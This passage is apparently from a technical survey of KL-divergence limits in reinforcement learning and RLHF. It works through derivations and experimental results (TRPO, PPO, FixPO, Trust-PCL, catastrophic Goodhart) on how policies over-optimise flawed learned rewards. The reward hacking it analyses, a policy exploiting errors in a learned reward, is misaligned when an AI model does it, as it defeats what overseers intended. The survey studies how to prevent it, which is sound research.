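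- **A reference policy.** A ceiling of D nats on the distance from a fixed policy limits the change in expected error to M√(2D), however many updates the learner makes.

A penalty measured from the reference policy sets such a ceiling indirectly. At the optimum, the penalty βD cannot exceed the gain in learned reward. If the learned reward lies between −S and S, Pinsker's inequality limits that gain to S√(2D), so D is at most 2S²/β² and the expected error changes by at most 2MS/β. This guarantee is informative only if β is larger than S, because the expected error can never change by more than 2M.

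### Resetting the reference

A reference reset removes the ceiling on total drift, and the effect on the ideal solution has a simple form. Training to the optimum with coefficient β and learned reward R gives

π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(R/β)

If π₁ becomes the new reference and training continues to the new optimum, the result is

π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(R/β) ∝ π_ref exp(2R/β)

After k rounds the exponent is kR/β, the same as in the solution of a single run from the original reference with coefficient β/k. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this identity in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assuming that every round reaches its optimum, the reward stays the same and the policy can represent each solution.

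In the pulling-speed example, a run with β = 0.02 ends at a mean of 10, the best speed. If each later round uses the previous round's final policy as its reference, the second ends at 15 and the third at 20, where the true reward of a pull is zero. A single run with β = 0.0067 would also end at 20. The same rule applies to a sequence of exact updates that each penalize KL from the current policy with coefficient β, since each update is one round. After n updates, the effective coefficient on KL from the starting policy is β/n, which approaches zero as training continues.

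The identity describes where ideal training ends, not how a real learner gets there. Ackermann and colleagues report that runs matched in this way reached similar learned rewards but different true rewards. They attribute the difference to sharp peaks in the learned reward, which long rounds of training between resets tend to avoid. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between actions. If the learned reward changes by more than K between two actions a distance δ apart, and K exceeds Lδ, the learned reward must be wrong about that pair. They prove that such pairs raise the loss on comparisons by at least

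2 [s(K) − s(Lδ)]² × P

where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and P is the probability that the policy produces such a pair. With L = 1, δ = 0.1 and K = 1, the extra loss is at least 0.085P. A policy on a flat peak produces few such pairs.

The argument assumes normally distributed actions and requires a measure of distance between actions, which is hard to define for text. It also covers only sharp errors. The learned straight-line reward for pulling speed rises by 0.1 per unit everywhere, while the true reward falls by 0.2 per unit at a speed of 20. The learned reward is flatter than the true one there, so searching for flat regions would not reveal the error. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour peaks that are flat but wrong.

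### Why resets preserve good responses

Huang and colleagues give a different argument for resets, based on how often a language model produces an optimal response. They define coverage as the average number of responses a model must generate to get an optimal one, so lower is better. If one response in six is optimal, the coverage is 6.

In one constructed example, the starting model has a coverage of at most 6, but basic policy-gradient training makes the optimal response exponentially rare before eventually recovering it. The average reward rises the whole time. The training changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average), which can favour a common, fairly good response over a rare, better one. Suppose the best response earns 1 and has probability 1/6, the second earns 0.9 and has probability 1/3, and the rest earn nothing.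 The average reward is then 0.47, and the products are 0.089 for the best response and 0.144 for the second, so the second response's score rises faster.

A KL penalty measured from the starting model does not prevent this collapse. The penalty must be weak for the policy to come close to the optimum, and in the example, a penalty that weak has a noticeable effect only after the probability of the optimal response has fallen almost to zero. With resets, the penalty can stay strong. If every round reaches its optimum, the probability of an optimal response never falls, and after t rounds the average reward is within β ln(C)/t of the maximum, where C is the starting model's coverage. With C = 6 and β = 1, coming within 0.01 of the maximum takes at most 180 rounds.

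A second theorem allows for inexact rounds, but only within a very small tolerance. For the same C and β, it guarantees a final reward within 0.01 of the maximum after 249 rounds if each round ends within about 6 billionths of a nat of its ideal solution. Under the same condition, for at least 80% of prompts, every policy along the way produces optimal responses at least half as often as the starting model does. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round.

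Huang and colleagues' theory assumes a bounded reward that the learner observes exactly, and treats each response as a single decision. The full convergence guarantees also assume a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, and a reward that is linear in the same features. They leave token-by-token effects and multi-round tasks as open problems.

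If the reward is wrong, the same formula bounds the number of rounds that exact training needs to exploit the error, and this number grows with the logarithm of the coverage. If the reward wrongly ranks a response highest, training needs less than eight times as many rounds to exploit it when it appears once in a million attempts as when it appears once in six. A real learner must still generate the response before it can reinforce it.

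*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) points out that a target built by exponentially reweighting a frozen reference can only keep or rebalance what that reference already contains. The paper also analyses TTT-Discover, which has a different objective, in a simple model with one old and one new kind of behaviour. In that model, TTT-Discover can end up putting all the probability on the kind with the higher reward if its KL penalty is too weak.

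### Errors without an upper limit

The bound M√(2ε) requires a finite M. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied learned rewards with no upper limit and found that protection depends on how rare very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They proved that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have both an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

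The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This increases the average reward by about c or more. The cost in D(π_new‖π_ref) is approximately

(c/t) ln [(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is exp(−t). In both cases c is 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
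|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the light tail, raising the average reward by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats. With the heavy tail, an update can achieve the same increase under any positive KL limit, however small. If the high rewards come from errors and the true reward has a light tail, the updated policy's true value stays close to that of the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

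The direction of the KL divergence also matters. TRPO limits D(π_old‖π_new). Moving a share c/t of the probability to behaviour with a very high reward t raises the average reward by about c, and increases this divergence by at most −ln(1 − c/t) nats, however rare that behaviour was before. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, that is about 0.01 nats. A limit in this direction therefore allows an arbitrarily large increase in the average of any reward that has no upper bound, even one with a light tail. A learner may not find such a policy, however, because it cannot reinforce behaviour so rare that it never appears in the data.

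Designers can respond to the heavy-tail result by bounding the learned reward or giving it a light tail. Rewards for current language models may already have light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one of them on 16,000 responses from a chat model, and found scores consistent with light tails. On random text, the evidence for one of the models was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that gave the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, but would raise average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a small part of the possible texts, so it does not rule out larger errors.

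Bounding the reward has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades stocks. If the designer bounds its reward, the program may be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. They also note that the extreme policies in their proof are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may not find them.

A learned reward can be unsafe even if its tails are light. Kwa and colleagues proved that as β approaches zero, the true value grows without limit if both the true reward and the error have light tails, the true reward has no upper limit, and the error is independent of it. The independence condition is doubtful. For example, if large errors occur only for responses of middling quality, selecting for a very high learned reward selects those responses, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality.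 Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why other researchers have measured over-optimisation in reward models with light tails.

### A smaller region with the same objective

A more basic objection is that a KL limit restricts how far the policy moves, but the learner still maximises the wrong reward. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, such limits can suppress useful improvement and obscure which objective the learner should pursue. The paper proposes a different objective, in which the learner minimises its largest regret over all rewards within a chosen distance b of the learned one. The regret for a given reward is how much less of it the policy obtains than the best policy for that reward would.

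The version of this method used for training measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes in reward over all actions. For the three grips, the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, so the distance is 3. With b = 3, the solution chooses the grips with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. This policy's true value is −0.33, compared with −1 for the greedy policy. Unlike the KL-limited update, the solution is the final policy, so further training on the same reward would not make it worse.

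The new objective still requires the designer to choose a size, b. If b is too small, the solution stays close to the greedy policy. As b grows, the solution approaches equal probabilities for all actions, but in this example it still gives the most probability to the worst grip because it relies on the learned ranking. The right b depends on the size of the reward error, which the designer doesn't know, just as when choosing a KL limit.

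KL limits can still be useful if the objection is right. Even with a sound objective, limiting each update keeps the advantage estimates usable and leaves time for new feedback. The proposed method has no explicit KL penalty, but it uses measured KL divergence to adjust b as the policy drifts.

### What the right size depends on

The same formulas show why one KL setting is unlikely to suit every task. Suppose the learned reward rises with slope g in each of d independent action dimensions, such as the joints of a robot arm, and the policy has standard deviation σ in each. With a KL budget of ε, an update moves the mean in each dimension by σ√(2ε/d). With a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the current policy, it moves each mean by gσ²/β.

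| Change in the task | Step per dimension with ε fixed | Step per dimension with β fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward multiplied by 10 | Unchanged | 10 times larger |
| Standard deviation halved | Halved | Quartered |
| Four action dimensions instead of one | Halved | Unchanged, with four times the total KL divergence |

If a KL budget is tuned on a single motor and then used on a complex robot, the policy for each joint can change much less per update. The worst-case loss grows with the square of the horizon, but neither kind of setting adapts to the horizon.

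For a single decision, the bound gives a rule for setting the KL limit based on the reward's accuracy. If the designer accepts a change in expected error of at most T per update, the limit should not exceed T²/(2M²), where M is the largest error on any action the new policy might take. With T = 0.1, this gives 0.005 nats for M = 1 and 0.125 nats for M = 0.2, so a reward that is five times more accurate allows a limit 25 times larger. The designer needs to know M to apply the rule, but comparisons of past behaviour do not reveal it.

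## Tests of fixed and adaptive KL budgets on control tasks

Most experiments on KL limits use simulated robots or video games, where the reward is a formula or the game's score. Because this reward is exact, the experiments test only how fast and steadily a learner improves. They can still show whether one budget works on many tasks, and whether adjusting the KL coefficient during training works better than fixing it.

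### One budget on many tasks

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO with a fixed budget of 0.01 nats in every experiment. The budget limited the KL divergence from the policy before the update, averaged over states. They trained policies to balance a pole on a cart, control three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo (a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker), and play seven Atari games from screen images. The policies had between six and 33,500 parameters. TRPO solved all four control problems. On Atari, one version outscored deep Q-learning, an earlier method, on four of the seven games, but it scored 10.8 on Breakout, where deep Q-learning scored 168. TRPO had only one run on each game, though scores varied substantially from run to run.

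A budget of 0.01 nats therefore works on quite different tasks. Schulman and colleagues tried no other budget, so we don't know whether it is the best one for any of them. They also adjusted the amount of data to the task, using 50,000 simulation steps per update for the swimmer and a million for the hopper and walker. Twenty times as much independent data reduces the noise in an average by a factor of about 4.5, which may have helped one budget work for all three robots.

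*Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a broader test. The method first reweights sampled actions exponentially, as REPS does, with a KL budget of 0.1 nats. It then fits a neural network to the reweighted actions under a second KL limit, measured from a copy of the policy that the learner refreshes every 250 training steps. This second limit is 0.0005 nats for the mean of the action distribution and 0.00001 nats for its covariance (its spread).

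With these values unchanged, the method learned 31 tasks, including three obstacle courses and a humanoid with 56 action dimensions. It performed about as well as two older methods on simple tasks and better on complex ones. The same settings also worked on a task in which a humanoid stands up, where returns reached 4 million, hundreds of times higher than on the other tasks. One would expect this, because the budget is measured in nats rather than in units of reward.

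The step this budget allows depends on the number of action dimensions. If an update divides 0.0005 nats evenly among them, each mean can move by 2.2% of a standard deviation with two dimensions, but only by 0.4% with 56. The results show that the smaller steps were still large enough for learning. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that tuning for each task would have improved all the methods they compared, but they do not report how much reward they lost by using a single setting.

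In the 2017 PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues used a clipping margin of 0.2 on the MuJoCo robots. On Atari, they started at 0.1 and reduced the margin steadily to zero during training.

### What happens when the budget changes

The 2017 PPO paper also compared limits of several sizes on seven MuJoCo tasks. Schulman and colleagues trained each setting three times per task, for one million steps each time. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy received 0 and the best result on each task received 1, then averaged each setting's scores over its 21 runs. Both KL penalties used D(π_old‖π), where π_old is the policy before the update.

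| Limit on each update | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping, margin c | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive β, target divergence in nats | 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed β | 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| None | – | −0.39 |

Having some limit mattered far more than its exact size. Without one, the average score was negative because training on one task, the two-legged "half cheetah", ended with a policy much worse than random. With a KL penalty, varying the target divergence over a tenfold range changed the average score by at most 0.06, and varying β from 1 to 10 changed it by at most 0.03.

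These averages are weak evidence that one setting suits every task. If half the tasks did best with β = 1 and the other half with β = 10, the two averages could still be almost equal. The paper doesn't report per-task scores for this comparison or the variation between runs. The gap of 0.02 between the best adaptive and the best fixed coefficient could easily be due to chance.

The small gap is also surprising because the same paper states that a fixed β is not sufficient, and the 2015 experiments seemed to support this. In those experiments, Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, an older method that uses a fixed penalty coefficient instead of the KL constraint. For the older method, they tried step sizes a factor of three apart and kept the best. It did well on the two easier control problems, but the hopper and walker trained with it never learned to move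 forward.

The two fixed penalties work differently, which may explain the conflict. The natural gradient takes one step based on a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, so a large gradient estimate can carry it far outside the region where the approximation holds. PPO penalizes the actual divergence and takes many small gradient steps. The reward rescaling in the standard PPO code may also have helped, because it removes much of the difference in scale that makes a fixed β hard to transfer between tasks.

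Abdolmaleki and colleagues' results show that the best size of KL limit can differ between tasks. On a task where a humanoid has to stand, removing the KL limits made learning unstable and considerably lowered the final score. Of three limits on the mean, the tightest, 0.001 nats, gave the best result. On an obstacle course with walls, a loose limit again lowered performance, but too tight a limit slowed learning. On the half cheetah, they fixed the limit on the mean, varied the one on the covariance, and concluded that stable performance required both limits.

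### Separate limits for the mean and the spread

Abdolmaleki and colleagues limit changes to the policy's mean and covariance separately because a single KL limit did not prevent the policy from becoming too narrow. Their method also fits the two separately. In the drawer example, suppose the arm's pulling speed has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pulls with high estimated value have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A joint fit moves the mean towards 6 and measures the spread of these pulls around their own mean, so it moves the variance from 1 towards 0.25. The separate fit holds the mean at 5 while it updates the variance. These pulls have a variance of 0.25 + 1² = 1.25 around 5, so the distribution widens.

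In tests on two standard mathematical functions, the separate updates first widened the distribution, then narrowed it once the mean reached the optimum. The joint fit narrowed it from the start and stopped short of the optimum, even with a KL limit and a wider initial distribution. How a given budget affects exploration therefore depends partly on how the method uses it.

In one dimension, the limit of 0.0005 nats lets the mean move by about 3% of a standard deviation each time the policy copy is refreshed, while the limit of 0.00001 nats lets the standard deviation change by about 0.3%. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes at least 219 refreshes.

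### PPO's rule for adjusting the coefficient

Instead of choosing β in advance, a designer can choose a target divergence and let the algorithm find a β that achieves it. PPO's rule measures the average divergence d after each update:

- if d is below the target divided by 1.5, halve β;
- if d is above the target multiplied by 1.5, double β.

The new β applies to the next update. With a target of 0.01 nats, β stays the same if d is between 0.0067 and 0.015. Schulman and colleagues found that updates far from the target were rare, and that neither the initial β nor the constants 1.5 and 2 mattered much.

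The rule reacts only after an update has been too large. Suppose the arm's learned reward is linear in speed and each update moves the mean by the amount that maximises the penalised objective. The divergence is then proportional to the square of the ratio of the reward's slope to β. If the slope suddenly grows tenfold, the next update has a divergence of 1 nat instead of 0.01. Each doubling of β divides the divergence by four, so the following updates have divergences of 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0156 nats. The last is still slightly too high, but another doubling gives 0.0039, which is too low. In this idealised case, β then alternates between two values, because each adjustment changes the divergence by a factor of 4 while the accepted range spans a factor of only 2.25.

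A hard budget would have kept all these updates within 0.01 nats. The adaptive rule therefore controls the typical update size but does not cap individual updates. This matters little if rewards change slowly, but more if the designer replaces or rescales the reward model during training.

PPO's developers also used the measured divergence to adjust the optimiser's step size, according to a target KL divergence, when they trained humanoids to run and steer.

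### Converting a budget into a coefficient

A penalty coefficient can also be calculated directly from the budget. In *Trust-PCL*, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) described a method that penalizes KL divergence but learns from both stored and new experience. They argue that the coefficient must depend on the distribution of rewards, so it needs tuning for each task and again during training, because the rewards change as the policy improves.

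Their conversion starts from the exponential solution for a KL penalty, applied to whole episodes. With coefficient β, the best new policy multiplies the probability of an episode with total reward R by exp(R/β) and rescales. Its divergence from the earlier policy is

D = average of [w R/β] − ln Z, where Z = average of exp(R/β) and w = exp(R/β)/Z

The averages are over episodes from the earlier policy, so one can compute D for any β and search for the value that matches the budget. Trust-PCL uses the latest 100 episodes and sets the total budget to ε times their average length, so ε acts as a budget per step.

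For example, suppose half the episodes earn 100 and half earn 200, all last 20 steps, and ε is 0.005. The total budget is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 nats, which allows the share of better episodes to rise from 50% to 72%. The matching β is 106. If every reward becomes ten times larger, β becomes 1,060 and the policy changes by the same amount. If the episodes instead last 40 steps and earn the same returns, the total budget doubles and β falls to about 70.

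The derivation assumes a predictable environment and no discounting. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet these conditions, but report that the conversion worked well anyway. With 100 episodes, the formula also cannot give a divergence above ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however small β is. It approaches this limit when all the weight falls on one episode. For a 1,000-step episode, ε = 0.005 requires 5 nats, so a search for the closest match would push β towards zero and remove most of the penalty.

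Trust-PCL measures divergence from a running average of past policy parameters, rather than from the policy just before the update or a fixed reference. This average corresponds on average to the policy about 100 training steps earlier. Because it moves with the policy, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it drifts in total.

Nachum and colleagues compared Trust-PCL with their own version of TRPO on six tasks. On the five MuJoCo tasks, Trust-PCL reached higher average rewards within ten million steps:

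| Task | TRPO | Trust-PCL |
|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 4,344 | 7,057 |
| Swimmer | 288 | 297 |
| Hopper | 3,517 | 3,805 |
| Walker | 2,838 | 5,027 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 4,348 | 6,104 |

Training became less stable as ε grew, and large values eventually lowered the reward. Both methods made negligible progress at best on a simulated humanoid.

These results support converting a budget into a coefficient, but they do not show that one budget works across tasks. Although the conversion makes the choice of ε independent of the reward's scale, Nachum and colleagues still searched for the best ε separately on each task, trying four values between 0.001 and 0.01 for Trust-PCL and four between 0.01 and 0.1 for TRPO. Their plots also leave out the worst of five runs.

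Implementation details can matter more than the KL setting. Nachum and colleagues list scores of 1,487, 2,838 and 6,029 for three versions of TRPO on the walker. The versions differed in several ways, including their value networks and how their developers tuned them. A budget that works well in one implementation may therefore perform differently in another, even on the same task.

### Enforcing the budget in every state

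Another approach is to adjust the KL penalty coefficient within each update and then correct any remaining violation. *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization* (Zentner, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces FixPO, a variant of PPO that works this way. Its budget limits the largest divergence from the pre-update policy in any state, rather than the average, so it also covers rare states if they appear in the batch.

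FixPO updates the policy in two phases. In the main phase, it takes gradient steps on the penalized objective and adjusts β after each small batch. It raises β when the largest divergence exceeds a third of the budget ε, and lowers β otherwise. The second phase follows each pass through the data. FixPO checks the divergence at every state in the batch, and if any exceeds ε, it takes steps aimed only at reducing the divergence and checks again, until none does.

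The correction usually takes few gradient steps. On the walker, it added 5 to 10 steps to the main phase's 160. When Zentner and colleagues removed the safety factor of three, so that the main phase aimed for the full budget, the correction often took more than 100 steps and rewards fell. They cannot guarantee how soon the correction ends. They also found that skipping it gave higher rewards on most tasks, although some of those runs did poorly because the budget was not reliably enforced.

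On six MuJoCo tasks with ten runs each, FixPO generally performed as well as or better than other methods with KL limits, and it avoided large drops in reward during training. It kept the walker's policy more random than PPO's clipping did, without an entropy bonus. Performance was about the same for any KL limit ε between 0.1 and 0.5 nats.

When Zentner and colleagues limited the average divergence instead of the largest, they had to search for the best ε on each task to get similar results. This suggests that a limit on the largest divergence may transfer more easily across tasks, possibly because tasks differ in how unevenly an update changes the policy across states. An average of 0.01 nats can mean a small change in every state or a change of 1 nat in one state out of a hundred. The same limit on the largest divergence rules out the second case.

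With the coefficient fixed at β = 10 on every task, training worked very well on the half cheetah and moderately well on the others, but rewards sometimes dropped sharply. The value 10 was chosen only after the adaptive rule had usually settled between 5 and 20. An adaptive run can therefore help a designer find a reasonable fixed value, but this requires training at least once with the rule.

Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, provided a larger test of transfer. FixPO used the same settings for every task, with three runs per task, and its average success rate was similar to those of PPO and a third method. PPO needed batches of 50,000 steps to remain stable. On three visual navigation tasks from DMLab-30, Zentner and colleagues raised ε to 1 nat, and FixPO matched a fast version of PPO over more than 100 million steps. Because they changed the budget for these tasks,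 their results do not establish a single value of ε for all domains.

The tests above all train a separate policy for each task. When Zentner and colleagues trained one policy on several DMLab-30 tasks at once, the policy could not improve on more than one task at a time under a single KL limit across all of them. A shared β based on the worst state would explain this, because a large change on one task raises the penalty for every other task. They proposed a separate β for each task but did not test it.

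### Noise and the choice between a cap and a price

Developers often prefer a hard budget because it is easier to tune than a coefficient. Lazić, Hao and colleagues (2021) show in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* that a hard budget has a drawback when the estimates are noisy. Their example has two actions with noisy rewards that average −Δ/2 and +Δ/2. In each round, the learner acts 20 times, estimates the gap between the average rewards, and updates its policy.

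An update under a hard KL budget uses the full budget, however small the estimated difference between the actions. When noise makes the worse action look better, the policy therefore moves towards that action until it reaches the limit. With a noise standard deviation of 1, this happens in at least 13% of rounds when Δ = 0.5 and at least 1.3% when Δ = 1.

Suppose the better action has probability 0.993, and a noisy estimate in one round makes it look worse by 0.2. With a KL budget of 0.1 nats, measured in the TRPO direction, its probability falls to 0.88. With a penalty of β = 1 per nat, it falls only to 0.992. The penalized update adds each estimated difference, divided by β, to the log-odds of the better action, so errors in opposite directions cancel over many rounds.

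Lazić and colleagues prove that the expected loss under a fixed budget grows in proportion to training time, because the learner never stops making mistakes. Under a KL penalty, the loss grows more slowly than training time. In runs of 100 rounds, the fixed-budget learner found the better action sooner but kept switching away from it, while the penalized learner settled on it.

The KL budget ε limits how far each mistake can move the policy. If the policy always chooses the better action, one misleading round can lower that action's probability from 1 to exp(−ε), which is 0.37 for ε = 1, 0.90 for ε = 0.1 and 0.99 for ε = 0.01. Reducing the budget during training would therefore make late mistakes smaller. The Atari experiments in "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" used a similar schedule, reducing the clipping margin to zero.

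More data also helps. With 2,000 actions per round instead of 20, noise would almost never reverse the sign of the estimate in this example. Lazić and colleagues attribute TRPO's practical success at least partly to good advantage estimates. Consistent with this, Schulman and colleagues used a million simulation steps per update for the hopper and walker.

The penalty's advantage depends on errors that average out, so it does not extend to a learned reward that consistently overrates one action.

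### Why published budgets are hard to compare

The budgets in these experiments range from 0.00001 to 1 nat, but the numbers limit different quantities.

| Method | KL measured from | Quantity limited | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Policy before the update | Average over states | 0.01 on all tasks |
| PPO with adaptive β | Policy before the update | Average over states, as a target | 0.003 to 0.03 tested |
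| Trust-PCL | Running average of past policies | Average per step of an episode | 0.001 to 0.01, chosen for each task |
| Separate mean and covariance limits | Copy refreshed every 250 steps | Averages over states, one for each part | 0.0005 and 0.00001 on 31 tasks |
| FixPO | Policy before the update | Largest in any state of the batch | 0.1 to 0.5 on MuJoCo, 1 on DMLab-30 |

A FixPO budget of 0.1 nats can be stricter than a TRPO budget of 0.01, because FixPO limits the KL divergence at every state while TRPO limits the average. If the policy changes by 0.5 nats at one state in a hundred and hardly changes at the rest, the average is about 0.005, so the update satisfies TRPO's limit but violates FixPO's.

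Total drift also depends on the number of updates. TRPO made 200 updates on each robot task, while a method that refreshes its policy copy every 250 training steps may make thousands. If every update shifts the policy equally in the same direction, 200 updates of 0.01 nats end 400 nats from the starting policy, and 2,000 updates of 0.0005 nats end 2,000 nats from it. The smaller per-update budget allows more total drift here, and none of the limits in the table would prevent it.

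### What an exact reward leaves untested

Even with an exact reward, the learner has to estimate the value of its actions, and it can exploit errors in those estimates. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give this as the reason for limiting changes in the policy's mean. In their tests on mathematical functions, where the action values were exact, they raised that limit 10,000-fold, from 0.0005 to 5 nats, which effectively removed it. A suitable budget can therefore depend strongly on the accuracy of the quantity that the learner maximises.

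New data can correct errors in value estimates, but not persistent errors in a learned reward. A KL budget that works well under an exact reward may therefore give no protection when the reward is wrong.

Errors also persist in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded data and cannot collect more. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) studied this problem in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, using a known reward but a learned model of how actions change the state. Earlier methods often took the policy that had collected the data as a fixed reference and kept the new policy close to it. Guo and colleagues argue that this confines the new policy too tightly to behaviour in the data.

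Guo and colleagues' method makes the learner pessimistic about the model. After each action, it draws several possible outcomes from a distribution over plausible models and continues with one of the worse ones, such as the second worst of ten. The method relies on this pessimism, rather than KL limits, to guard against model errors that new data cannot correct. It uses KL regularisation only to search for a policy through a series of restricted improvements. Without tuning for each task, the method clearly outperformed the previous best on 9 of 18 standard benchmark settings and was competitive on the others. These overall scores do not show how much the KL term contributed.

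A sweep of KL budgets under an exact reward can even favour the more dangerous budget. In the drawer example, the mean speed starts at 5 and the best speed is 10. The example assumes that the standard deviation stays at 1 and that a learner with the exact reward stops at the best speed. The table gives the true reward of a pull at the mean speed.

| Updates | Budget (nats) | Trained on the exact reward | Trained on the straight-line learned reward |
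|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.66 |

After 20 updates with the exact reward, the budget of 0.1 nats does better than the other budget because the policy reaches the best speed sooner. With the learned reward and the same budget, the policy has already passed the best speed by then. After 40 updates with the exact reward, the two budgets perform equally well, although one of them would be harmful with the learned reward.

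The smaller budget only delays this harm. Experiments with an exact reward cannot detect it, because the learner maximises the same reward that is used to measure success.

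## Control experiments with learned or flawed rewards

Researchers have also trained simulated controllers on inaccurate rewards. Some fit the reward to comparisons, and others write a formula that leaves out something important. The simulator still computes the true reward, so they can measure how much of it each policy receives. These experiments provide more evidence about protection against reward errors than tests under an exact reward do, but few vary the size of the KL limit.

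### One comparison per update

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, combined a KL budget with a reward learned from very few comparisons. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Fit a reward to all the comparisons collected so far.
2. Improve the policy on this reward, within a KL budget ε.
3. Make ten attempts at the task with the new policy.
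4. Ask which is better, a promising new attempt or the best earlier one.

The first round uses two comparisons and each later round uses one. In the experiments, a program made these comparisons by adding up the true reward, so they contained no human error.

The learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with 25 weights in the smallest task and 700 in the largest, where 40 rounds supplied only 41 comparisons. Many different rewards fit so few comparisons, so Wirth and colleagues tried two ways of choosing among them. A linear program keeps each weight between −1 and 1 and maximises the margin by which preferred attempts outscore the others, counting wrongly ranked pairs double. A slower Bayesian method draws 100,000 sets of weights according to how well they explain the comparisons, then uses either their average or the most likely set.

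The policy update, called actor-critic REPS, first relabels all recorded data with the newest reward and estimates the action values Q(s,a). It then reweights the recorded states and actions within the budget, as REPS does, with an extra constraint that keeps the average features of the visited states unchanged. Finally, it fits a new policy to the reweighted data. The budget applies only to the reweighting, and no later step checks how far the fitted policy has moved.

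Wirth and colleagues adopted the KL limit to control exploration. If the policy loses its randomness slowly, its attempts stay varied, and comparisons between varied attempts reveal more about the reward. They do not present the limit as a guard against reward errors, but it could help indirectly by improving the data used to correct those errors.

They tested the method on four tasks, with 20 runs on most of them and 10 on the last:

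- **Gridworld.** The squares have similar rewards, which makes the true reward hard to recover. The linear program did best and outperformed an earlier preference-based method.
- **Bicycle.** The policy has to keep a bicycle balanced for 50 steps. The linear program and the Bayesian average performed almost equally well.
- **Swing-up.** The policy swings a pendulum upright. The linear program was the fastest to reach a return of about −1,900, where every version stalled, but the most likely Bayesian weights converged first.
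- **Acrobot.** The policy swings a two-link pendulum to a target. After 15 rounds the median return was −211.3, compared with −385.2 for an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz.

The acrobot result does not isolate the effect of the KL limit, because the two methods differ in more than the policy update. Wirth and colleagues also tuned ε by hand on these tasks. They do not report the values they chose or the results with other values, so their experiments cannot show how badly an untuned ε would have performed. Tuning ε would be harder for a designer without access to the true reward, because a higher learned reward does not prove that a setting is better.

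### Varying the budget under a learned reward

Later experiments with a revised version of actor-critic REPS did vary the budget, from 0.1 to 0.5 nats, on the same four tasks.

| Task | Effect of the budget |
|---|---|
| Gridworld | Larger budgets learned slightly faster; about 0.3 was a good compromise |
| Swing-up | Results improved from 0.1 to 0.2 and were clearly worse near 0.4 |
| Acrobot | Little effect |
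| Bicycle | Little effect, with a slight advantage near 0.25 in the weaker runs |

A budget between 0.2 and 0.3 would have worked reasonably well on all four tasks. On the swing-up task, the harm from a large budget appeared first in the weakest quarter of runs, so a designer who looked only at the median could have missed it. One explanation is that large steps help only if the learned reward quickly becomes accurate. A larger step produces attempts that differ more from the old ones, but a very greedy policy produces new attempts that are too similar to each other to compare usefully.

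The revised method had a second safeguard, which probably made large budgets look less harmful. Whenever the learned reward changed, the method re-evaluated every earlier policy and started the next update from the one that now scored best. It measured the KL divergence from that starting policy, which on the gridworld was on average 2.6 rounds old with ε = 0.1 and 4.4 rounds old with ε = 0.5. The method could therefore undo a bad step taken under an early, faulty reward once new comparisons exposed the fault. If the comparisons never exposed it, the method would also use the faulty reward to choose the starting policy.

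### Tying the budget to confidence

Wirth and colleagues proposed linking ε to the confidence of the reward estimate, so that the policy could take larger steps when the estimate is reliable, but they did not specify a rule. One possibility is to set ε to the earlier limit for a single decision, T²/(2M²), with the largest reward error M equal to two standard deviations of the Bayesian estimate. Halving the standard deviation would then quadruple ε for the same tolerated error T.

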